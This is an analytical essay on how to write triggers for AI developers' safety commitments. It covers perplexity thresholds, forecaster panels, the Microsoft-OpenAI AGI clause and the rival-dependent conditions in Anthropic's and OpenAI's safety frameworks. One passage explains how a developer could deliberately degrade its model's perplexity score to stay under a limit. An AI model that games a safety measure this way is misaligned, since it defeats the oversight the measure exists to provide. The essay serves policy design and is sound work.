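For Ebola and related viruses, the first payment required at least 250 deaths, and the largest, 150 million dollars, required 2,500. Payment also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. An Ebola outbreak declared in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed nearly 2,300 people, the second-largest toll on record, but neighbouring Uganda had only a handful of cases. The bonds paid nothing, though the fund's separate pool of donor cash provided about 61 million dollars.

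The conditions for a coronavirus included a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, deaths in more than one country, and evidence that cases in the eligible countries were still growing. COVID-19 had killed more than 2,500 people by the end of February 2020. The wait alone ruled out any payment until 24 March, counting from 31 December 2019, when the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the first cases. AIR Worldwide confirmed on 17 April that the outbreak met all the conditions, eleven weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency. The fund then paid about 196 million dollars to 64 countries, an average of about 3 million each.

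The wait kept investors from losing money to outbreaks that soon died down, and the second-country rule restricted the cover to diseases that were spreading. But anyone trying to stop an epidemic needs the money before it is clear that there is one. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, made this criticism in *Pandemic bonds: designed to fail in Ebola* (2019), during the Congolese outbreak. The fund also required all its conditions to be met, so, as with the assist clause, one unmet condition was enough to block payment. It also relied on confirmed deaths, which governments undercount where laboratories are scarce.

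The Bank had checked its design against the past and said that such a fund could have released 100 million dollars as early as July 2014. That was probably right, but the West African epidemic had spread through three countries at once, so it fit the rule requiring spread to a second country. The next outbreak stayed almost entirely inside one country. The Bank dropped its plans for a second round of bonds in 2020. Drafters of AI triggers should test their numbers against several imagined scenarios, including one in which the danger first appears somewhere unexpected, such as in a small model or one that only the developer's staff can use.

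### Perplexity from scratch

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and researchers have used it for decades.

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, a tester takes text that it did not train on and records the probability it gave to each token that did come next. Suppose these probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 for three tokens in a row. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Researchers call the average penalty, here about 0.77, the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. The perplexity is e^0.77,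 or about 2.2, which means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

OpenAI scores the base model, which is the model after pretraining (learning to predict an enormous body of text) and before the further training that makes it a useful assistant. Pachocki thinks of pretraining as building a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and later techniques only bring it out, so he expects surprising new capabilities to come mainly from better compression.

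The published values, as Free Press Journal lists them, are log-perplexities on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The percentages below are calculated from these values, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI reports at that level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
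| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason productively in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Pachocki expects further new abilities but does not know which |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model scoring about 0.76 and began getting answers one after another. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these scores, and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for whatever appears next. The drafter of a trigger meant to stop a model before it acquires a dangerous ability therefore cannot derive the right number from the ability. The drafter can only pick a number somewhat below the lowest score anyone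 has yet reached and hope that the ability does not appear before models get there.

The scores have also begun to fall quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after February 2026. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate but less than five months at the faster one. A limit that looked distant in January could have become urgent by the summer, so a developer that sets one needs to check often how close it is.

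Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called it much better than compute alone for this reason (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). A developer can also track perplexity during pretraining and stop training partway.

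### What a limit on perplexity would miss

One of four weaknesses Pachocki lists in his own measure, according to Mint's *Explained*, is that different labs' scores are hard to compare, because the labs test on different data and train on different mixtures. Microsoft's AI chief has also objected that labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. Differences in how models divide text into tokens add to the problem. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total penalty of 200. If one divides the file into 250 tokens, its average is 0.8. If the other uses longer tokens and needs 200, its average is 1.0. A common limit of 0.9 would stop the first model and allow the second. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether its graph corrects for this.

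This problem seems solvable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov adjusted the scores of 19 models for differences in how they split text into tokens, and tested them on web pages, code and other text published after their training data ended. Scores on his three mixtures of data agreed closely. He could do this because the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on its unreleased base models.

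Perplexity also does not correspond to any task people care about, and it does not reliably show which model gives more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) showed that a more confident model gets a better perplexity score only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the extra confidence. Suppose model A ranks the correct token first nine times in ten, giving it a probability of 0.6, but gives it a probability of 0.0001 the tenth time. Model B ranks the correct token first six times in ten, giving it a probability of 0.5, and gives it 0.4 the other four times. Model A is right 90 percent of the time and has a log-perplexity of about 1.38. Model B is right 60 percent of the time but has a log-perplexity of about 0.78, which is much better because lower is better.

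Perplexity also leaves out every improvement made after pretraining. According to Pachocki, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly improves capability without lowering perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity although they were released almost three years apart, and that the larger GPT-4.5, released between them, scores about as well as the later GPT-5.5. A perplexity limit set between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, a far better reasoner.

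Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and fitted a line predicting each model's score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (plausible range 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same applies at the frontier, limiting perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers straightforwardly, and developers who had reached the limit would presumably put more effort into methods it doesn't restrict, so progress might be faster than he estimates. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* also points out that modelling assumptions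 determine the size of the index's points, so the "half the speed" estimate partly depends on those assumptions.

The last weakness on Pachocki's list is that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity. No model can predict real text perfectly, since people write unexpected things. As models approach the minimum, he expects smaller reductions in perplexity to bring larger jumps in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps between safety reviews.

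A developer could also make its score worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes a Z, which would have infinite perplexity however able it was at everything else. More subtly, a developer could worsen its score from 0.70 to 0.76 by spoiling the prediction of just one token in every 200, adding a penalty of 12 each time. Few users would notice, particularly if later training repaired the damage. A rule against this would have to cover the training method as well as the result, and somebody would have to inspect that method.

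### Why outsiders cannot yet check OpenAI's numbers

OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and published the results. The test text is a held-out sample from its internal codebase, so outsiders can't download it. Pachocki defends the choice by saying that OpenAI relies on these figures most, though he admits that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2. OpenAI also admits that the sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, and Ivanov found that switching from code to other text made little difference among open models, but neither could test OpenAI's models.

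Developers could train on a published test, so it would be better for an outside body to collect fresh text after each model finishes training, keep it secret, and run the base model on it at the developer's premises. The body could report the prediction loss per character, which doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. It would also need to know that the model it tested was the one the company went on to use.

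Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for trouble in a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Of the six parts of a conditional commitment, the proposal so far has only the action (stop) and half of the trigger (what to measure).

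OpenAI's statement of 30 November went a little further. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and they proposed setting thresholds using perplexity and other evaluations, according to Anews. They also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safeguards improve and people's own capabilities grow. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and it asked every leading developer to make the same commitment.

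A limit relative to people is harder to measure than a limit on perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, but no point on the scale represents human ability. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how well people predict English by asking them to guess the next letter of a text, so someone could in principle estimate a human score. But that score would measure how well people predict OpenAI's code, which is far from what Altman is worried about. He described the limits as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

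Even so, publishing gave rivals a clearer view of OpenAI's progress and made it harder for OpenAI to claim later that its pretraining has stalled. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric around which to create limits. Anthropic has said that it prefers capability evaluations, though Don't Worry About the Vase complains that the company has not named a specific one. The disagreement is partly over which error is worse. A capability test can show that a model is dangerous, but it may do so late or not at all. A perplexity limit can take effect early, but it will stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

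### Forecasts and the rule for combining them

A drafter can base the condition on people's forecasts of what future models will do, rather than on measurements of current models. The assist clause does this when it refers to a "better-than-even chance" within two years. A forecast can draw on all kinds of evidence, including rumours and trends that no test captures. But different people will give different probabilities, so the clause needs a rule for turning them into one answer.

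Suppose OpenAI had appointed five forecasters to estimate the chance that a rival would build AGI within two years, and they answered 35, 45, 55, 60 and 70 percent. The median is 55, which is better than even, so the trigger is met. Now suppose someone objects to the forecaster who answered 70 because she used to work for the rival. Without her, the median is halfway between 45 and 55, which is exactly 50, so the trigger is not met, although none of the forecasters has changed their estimate.

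| Rule | All five forecasters | Without the one at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Median above 50 | 55, met | 50, not met |
| Average above 50 | 53, met | 48.75, not met |
| Most forecasters above 50 | 3 of 5, met | 2 of 4, not met |

The objection may be fair, so the drafter should settle who may forecast, what disqualifies a forecaster and who replaces them before anyone has seen the answers. An odd number of forecasters avoids ties, and the wording "at least 50 percent" would have settled this tie in favour of the trigger. A later section covers the margin of error around such a threshold.

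The choice between the median and the average matters more when someone answers dishonestly. If the forecaster at 35 lowers his answer to 0, the median stays at 55 but the average drops from 53 to 46. The median is therefore better protected against one extreme answer, but pressure on the forecaster in the middle can still move it below 50 if she changes her answer from 55 to 49.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the rule. Forecasters asked about "AGI" may each have a different system in mind, and someone who wants a low number can define it strictly. A better question names a task and a date, such as whether any company will announce by 30 June that a model has done a particular piece of work without help. Questions like this have answers within months, so the panel builds up a record and outsiders can see whose judgement to trust. But they are only indirectly connected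 to AGI, so the drafter is using another proxy.

Forecasts go out of date faster than any other kind of condition. One made in January 2026, before OpenAI's pretraining sped up, would have been outdated by spring. A clause should set the dates of the panel's votes and require an extra vote after some outside event, such as the release of a new model by any leading company.

### The case for vague wording

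Compute, death counts and perplexity can all be inaccurate measures of the danger they stand for. A broad standard applied by a judge, such as "poses an unacceptable risk", avoids this problem because it refers to the danger itself. This is the main argument for leaving some wording vague on purpose.

Albert Choi and George Triantis give the fullest version of the argument for vague terms in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), which is about contracts to buy companies. Months can pass between signing such a contract and completing the purchase, and the buyer usually keeps the right to withdraw if the company suffers a "material adverse change". The parties could have agreed on a number instead, such as a 20 percent fall in profits. Choi and Triantis argue that such numbers capture only part of what the buyer cares about, and that sellers can manipulate them, for example by bringing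 forward next quarter's sales. A court applying the vague phrase can consider all the circumstances. Even the expense of going to court, usually counted as a drawback of vague terms, can be useful. Because a lawsuit is expensive, the seller knows that the buyer won't invoke the clause over a small disappointment but will if the company is collapsing.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow offers another reason in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule takes more work to write, because someone has to decide the answer in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply. The work in advance is worthwhile if the same situation will come up thousands of times, as with speeding. AGI will probably arrive only once, in a form nobody can describe today, so it is a poor candidate for a detailed rule.

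Rules also tend to stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. In the 1970s the US government required banks to report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, and it kept that figure for more than fifty years while prices rose about sevenfold. As a result, the rule came to cover people buying a used car with cash. A standard such as "unusually large" would have adjusted as prices rose.

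However, a standard is only as good as the judge who applies it. Choi and Triantis were writing about contracts between two companies with opposed interests and an independent court. Each side can sue, obtain the other's documents and question its executives under oath. Many of these disputes go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, whose earlier decisions tell both sides roughly what the phrase means. The court is demanding and did not let a buyer withdraw from a merger on this ground until 2018, when the health-care company Fresenius escaped its agreement to buy the drug maker Akorn. The judge wrote well over 200 pages explaining why Akorn's decline was bad enough.

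An AI developer's promise to the public usually has none of this. Only one side wrote it, no one has a clear right to sue, and the evidence stays inside the company. The cost of litigation can't deter frivolous claims if there is no litigation. The judge in the previous section who found the trigger met about three times in 10,000 was applying vague words to a case he didn't want to decide. With such a judge, the flexibility that Choi and Triantis value goes to the person it was supposed to restrain. A crude number would be better, even one as flawed as 10^25 FLOP, if outsiders can read it.

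A drafter with an independent judge can use both a number and a standard. In the EU's arrangement, the number determines which models get attention and who has the burden of proof, and the standard decides the hard cases. A developer's promise could similarly use a compute figure or a perplexity score to start a review, and let an outsider make the final judgment on whether the danger is real. The developer would have to show that the model was safe, and the promised action would apply until it did. Errors in the number would then matter less, because they would cause an unnecessary review or leave out a model that the judge could still call in, rather than lead directly to the wrong result.

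The threshold will still need changing, and whoever can change it can also undo the commitment. The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold as technology develops, but the European Parliament and member state governments then have three months to object. OpenAI has proposed that limits should rise as confidence in safeguards grows, but has not proposed who would have to be confident.

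## From a concept to a number to a panel: the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI resemble the parties Choi and Triantis had in mind. From 2019 their contract made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. They first defined AGI as a concept, then reportedly as a sum of money, and then had a panel of experts decide whether OpenAI had achieved it. In April 2026 they seem to have removed the condition.

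### 2019: OpenAI decides

Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power and did not want to earn it by building a product, since that would have changed its focus. It announced that it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Keeping AGI out of the deal presumably left OpenAI's nonprofit free to decide how AGI should benefit everyone.

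The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* shows that the 36-page agreement used the Charter's definition almost word for word, so it had the same problem with "most economically valuable work". Accounts differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. Piedmont Exedra (2026), reporting from the trial, wrote that Microsoft had no interest in technology developed after AGI, which would leave it with the older models. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes the clause as cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights altogether.

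OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). This was self-assessment, but OpenAI's incentive was the opposite of the one in the assist clause. A finding that it had built AGI would free OpenAI of its largest licensee, so it had a reason to make that finding early rather than late. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would call a strong model AGI too soon. Microsoft gained from every year of delay, since it also received 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

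OpenAI never declared AGI. It relied on Microsoft's money and computers, and a court might have closely examined a doubtful claim. But the power to declare AGI was still useful to OpenAI, which could raise it whenever the two companies renegotiated. A party that agrees to a vague trigger controlled by the other side should expect to make concessions later, even if the other side never invokes it.

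### 2023: AGI as 100 billion dollars

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under an unpublished 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits, about 100 billion dollars, owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

A sum of money looks much firmer than "most economically valuable work", and it addressed Microsoft's fear that a model could count as AGI just by doing well on tests. But profit is a poor measure of capability. Apple earned more than 100 billion dollars in its 2025 financial year, mostly from phones. A system that could do any office job might earn very little if several companies sold equally good ones at cost, or if OpenAI gave it away, as its mission might well lead it to do. Sharing the benefits of AGI more widely would therefore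 delay the point at which the system counted as AGI under the contract.

The reported wording was also less precise than the number in it. "Ability to generate" requires a forecast, and the reports mention no period. Suppose a system could make 5 billion dollars in profit a year. Someone who expects it to sell for twenty years would say the condition is already met, while someone who counts a single year would say OpenAI is 95 billion dollars short. They would also have to agree whether to subtract the cost of training the next model.

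For Microsoft, though, the number measured roughly the right thing, because Microsoft wanted its return before a declaration of AGI could cut it off. Its planning documents from early 2023 set a target of 92 billion dollars, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. If that target and the 100 billion counted the same profits, Microsoft expected to receive most of the total. The condition had become an ordinary commercial term, under which investors kept their rights until the technology could pay them back. Outsiders who read the Charter would have assumed that AGI still had the meaning given there.

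When a number replaces a concept in a contract, the parties will choose a number that tracks what they care about, and it may no longer protect whoever the concept was meant to protect. Drafters can catch this by imagining a case where the number and the concept give different answers, such as a free AGI or a very profitable chatbot, and asking whom the result would favor.

The number did not clearly settle who would judge, either. In Nolan's account, OpenAI could still decide alone until October 2025. If both reports are right, the companies had agreed on a criterion but left OpenAI to decide whether it had been met.

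### October 2025: the expert panel

By 2025, OpenAI needed an agreement with Microsoft to finish turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Nolan describes the negotiations, which took nearly a year, as the main obstacle to that plan. Microsoft wanted to remove the risk that OpenAI would suddenly declare AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration.

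The companies also changed what depended on the answer.

| Term | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | In 2032, with or without AGI; the rights now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030, whichever came first |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | When the panel verified AGI |
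| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and its cloud service Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers | "Until" AGI |
| Limits on the compute Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declared AGI |

Tying Microsoft's rights to models and products to a fixed date probably protected it more than the panel did. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft could have lost everything that came after AGI once AGI was declared. Now a wrong finding would make it lose its exclusivity, a stream of payments, and research methods that it would lose after 2030 anyway. Drafters who can't make a trigger reliable can still limit the damage from a mistake by tying some rights to fixed dates instead.

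The last three rows of the table use three different events. If OpenAI declared AGI in March and the panel agreed in September, Microsoft's compute limits would end in March and the payments in September. Microsoft's exclusivity might end on either date, or earlier, when OpenAI finished building the system. The full contract may be more precise than the published summary, but a clause that mentions AGI several times should name one dated event and use it throughout.

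The panel took away OpenAI's power to end Microsoft's rights simply by declaring AGI. Nolan counts this as a win for Microsoft. OpenAI still controlled the timing, since under the published terms the panel only checks a declaration that OpenAI has made. No one else could start the process, and Microsoft had no reason to want it started.

Neither company published the panel's membership, criteria or procedure. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* asked who would choose the experts, and OpenAI declined to give further details. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* concluded that the two companies with the most at stake were still making the decision themselves. That goes a little far, because Microsoft and OpenAI wanted opposite answers and each would probably resist experts who leaned towards the other. But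 the article is right that the companies had left a lot open, at least in public.

Suppose the panel had to apply the 2019 definition. One expert thinks "most economically valuable work" includes building houses and nursing patients, and another thinks it means work at a computer. They can agree on every test result and still vote differently about the same model. Nolan's paraphrase of OpenAI's definition refers to "cognitive tasks", and the word "cognitive" would settle the point in favour of the second expert. If the contract does not settle it, whoever appoints the experts can do so by choosing people whose views are already known. The parties would then be arguing over appointments instead of the meaning of AGI, which is easier to do in private.

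Neither company's chief executive seemed to think the panel's question was sensible. Altman had said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said in February that it was nonsensical for a company to award itself an AGI milestone. OpenAI had written in March that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, it is hard to name the day AGI arrived, yet 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue depended on a panel doing so.

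### February and April 2026: from "unchanged" to gone

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day it issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the terms between the two companies had not changed. The contractual definition of AGI "remains the same", the statement said, as does the process for deciding whether OpenAI has achieved it. This confirmed that the contract contained a definition, but outsiders still could not read it.

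By then the condition was a problem for investors as well as for Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). An investor that large would want to know how long OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, which depended on an unnamed panel applying an unpublished test. OpenAI was also considering a public offering, for which it would have to explain the same uncertainty to prospective shareholders.

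Two months later the companies changed the terms. Microsoft (2026) announced that from 27 April its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

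Willison, Directions on Microsoft and Field (in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*) all read the line about payments as the end of the AGI clause, though the words "AGI" and "panel" don't appear in it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported that reading in September, when he told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

Microsoft could now count on payments until 2030 or the cap, whatever OpenAI declared. OpenAI gave up the chance that the payments would end early in exchange for a cap on them and the freedom to sell elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that the two companies' reasons were clearer financial terms and room to make deals with others.

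The Information put the cap at 38 billion dollars, a figure that Reuters could not verify at the time, according to Mint. At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach that cap after earning 190 billion dollars of revenue that counts towards it:

38 ÷ 0.20 = 190

A bookkeeper could apply this condition. Like the 2023 definition, it is a sum of money, but in 2023 the parties used profit as a proxy for AGI, whereas here they wanted to limit payments and did so directly. They also kept the 2030 date, which in October had been the outer limit for the research rights, and used it in place of a decision by the panel.

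### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the new terms, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters, "I think we're there," referring to AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

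A year earlier, a careless remark like Brockman's would have been very expensive. Under the 2019 terms, a formal declaration to the same effect could have ended Microsoft's claim on whatever OpenAI built next. Under the October 2025 terms, such a declaration would have sent the question to the panel, with the revenue share and research rights at stake, and Microsoft's lawyers would have urgently wanted to know whether Brockman had spoken for OpenAI. Under the April terms, his remark had no contractual consequences. Brockman might have said the same thing under the earlier terms, since companies often make large claims at launches, but the remark is weak evidence about Astra because OpenAI no longer had to prove the claim to anyone who would lose money if it were accepted.

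### When the promise is to the public

Microsoft and OpenAI were able to remove the condition because each had something to trade. For both, AGI was mainly a risk to income, and a date and a cap dealt with that risk better than a definition could. The drafter of any commercial contract should first ask whether the parties need the difficult condition or would accept a fixed date or a monetary cap instead.

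The lesson doesn't apply well to promises like the assist clause. OpenAI can't replace the clause's condition with a date, because a duty to stop competing on 1 January 2030 would make no sense if no rival were close to AGI. A promise to pause training has the same problem. But some smaller promises would work without a trigger. OpenAI could commit to sharing its safety methods with other developers every six months, starting now, and nobody would have to decide how near AGI was.

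The larger difference is in who has to agree. Before Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, it could insist on something in return. The 2019 AGI clause had also given the public some protection by keeping the most powerful technology out of a commercial licence, but the public had no part in the negotiations when the companies began trading that protection away in October 2025, by first extending Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware came closest to negotiating for the public. They won concessions that year because OpenAI wanted their consent to its restructuring, but they had less leverage once they had given it.

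Musk's lawsuit shows how hard it is for anyone else to intervene. He acknowledged in court that no contract set the terms of his early donation to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He had relied on his understanding of its mission and on its corporate charter. On 18 May 2026 a unanimous jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed all his claims, including one against Microsoft, according to Microsoft's lawyers at Dechert (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

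The verdict was based on the time limit for suing, so it gives little guidance on when a company has broken a promise about its mission. It does suggest that a vague promise may be hard to enforce if the company moves away from it gradually. Someone who sues early can't show a clear breach, and by the time the breach is clear, the time limit may have passed. A dated trigger helps here too, because it fixes the day the time limit starts to run.

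Brockman's remark may matter more for the assist clause than it did for Microsoft. The Charter's promise applies when a rival comes close to AGI "before we do". If OpenAI has already built AGI, no rival can get there first, and OpenAI could treat the promise as lapsed. In 2025 Microsoft bargained for a panel to check a declaration that OpenAI has built AGI, but no one has the right to such a check on behalf of the people the Charter addresses.

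## Conditions that depend on what rivals do

A company deciding whether it has built AGI can use its own test results. When its promise depends on what another company has built, or how carefully, it has just as much stake in the answer but far less information. The "before we do" condition in the assist clause has this problem, and so do parts of two safety policies. Anthropic promises to delay its models if its rivals are far enough behind or careful enough, and OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival is careless.

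### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made the company's pause depend on what competitors do. Earlier versions read like a promise to pause regardless of what others did. Karnofsky, defending the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that those versions had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that if the promise had depended on others all along, Anthropic could have written that. The commenter is right about the drafting, because rivals can learn from a stated condition what they would have to do to keep Anthropic bound, but not from a general right to amend.

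The conditions are now in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Two of them can force a delay, and both apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself has found could replace its researchers or has doubled the pace of AI progress.

The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must hold back both its work on the model and the model's release for as long as it lacks one. The duty lapses once Anthropic stops believing that it has a "significant lead". The commitment therefore requires clear evidence to take effect, but only a change of belief to end.

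The commitment gives no number for "soon" or "significant". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic can usually ignore the Chinese developers if "soon" means within three months, but if it means within a year, Anthropic would need clear evidence about them too, which it could hardly ever get.

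The lead also limits how long the delay can last. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and counts any lead of two months or more as significant. If its rival continues at the same speed, Anthropic can delay for one month before the promise lapses, whether or not the risk is contained by then. Karnofsky thought safeguards for the higher capability levels might require a pause of years, which is longer than any lead of the size Amodei describes.

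The second condition is "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If this condition is met, Anthropic must match or exceed their protection, "as far as we can tell", and delay until it can. The table shows what follows from each state of the evidence.

| What Anthropic can show about its rivals | What it has promised |
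|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none is close | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is no longer significant |
| Strong evidence that every close rival has strong safeguards | Match them, and delay if necessary |
| At least one close rival has weak safeguards | No delay |
| The evidence is unclear | No delay; Anthropic uses its "best judgment" |

The last two rows probably describe most situations in which a pause would matter. The word "all" makes the second row's condition harder to meet as more companies approach the frontier. If each close rival has a 0.7 chance of satisfying Anthropic, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.34 with three rivals and 0.12 with six. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, likewise complains that a slowdown pledge Anthropic tied to its rivals in June "never has to be kept, because one of them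 never will".

The appendix's third condition applies when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear. Anthropic then promises a "significant effort" to match the safeguard, but not necessarily a delay. A single good example triggers this promise, so this condition is the most likely of the three to have any effect.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If a comparison with rivals plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on that comparison to justify continuing, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards. Few companies have accepted a similar duty. But Anthropic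 may redact the published version, and the appendix does not separately require it to announce that a condition has been met or has lapsed. An outsider might learn of a lapse only from the next Risk Report, which comes every three to six months.

Anthropic has said it expects that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether a condition has been met. It also remains free to pause when no condition requires it, as it did in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy framework on the speed of AI research, which would be an obvious place to define "significant" numerically.

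### OpenAI's "comparable safeguards"

OpenAI's condition dates from April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay "more protective", which the framework itself explains as more protective than the other developer's. The framework also calls for OpenAI to share information to support that claim.

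Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. No outsider helps decide whether a rival has been careless. But OpenAI must make any relaxation public, so the rival could dispute it.

"Releases" is the easiest word in the clause to check, but it doesn't cover a rival that uses a dangerous model only internally. Free Press Journal reports that in September 2026 Altman said frameworks of this kind focus mainly on deploying finished models, and that he wanted new tools for the development stage. He did not withdraw the framework, which OpenAI had called the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document for regulators that year.

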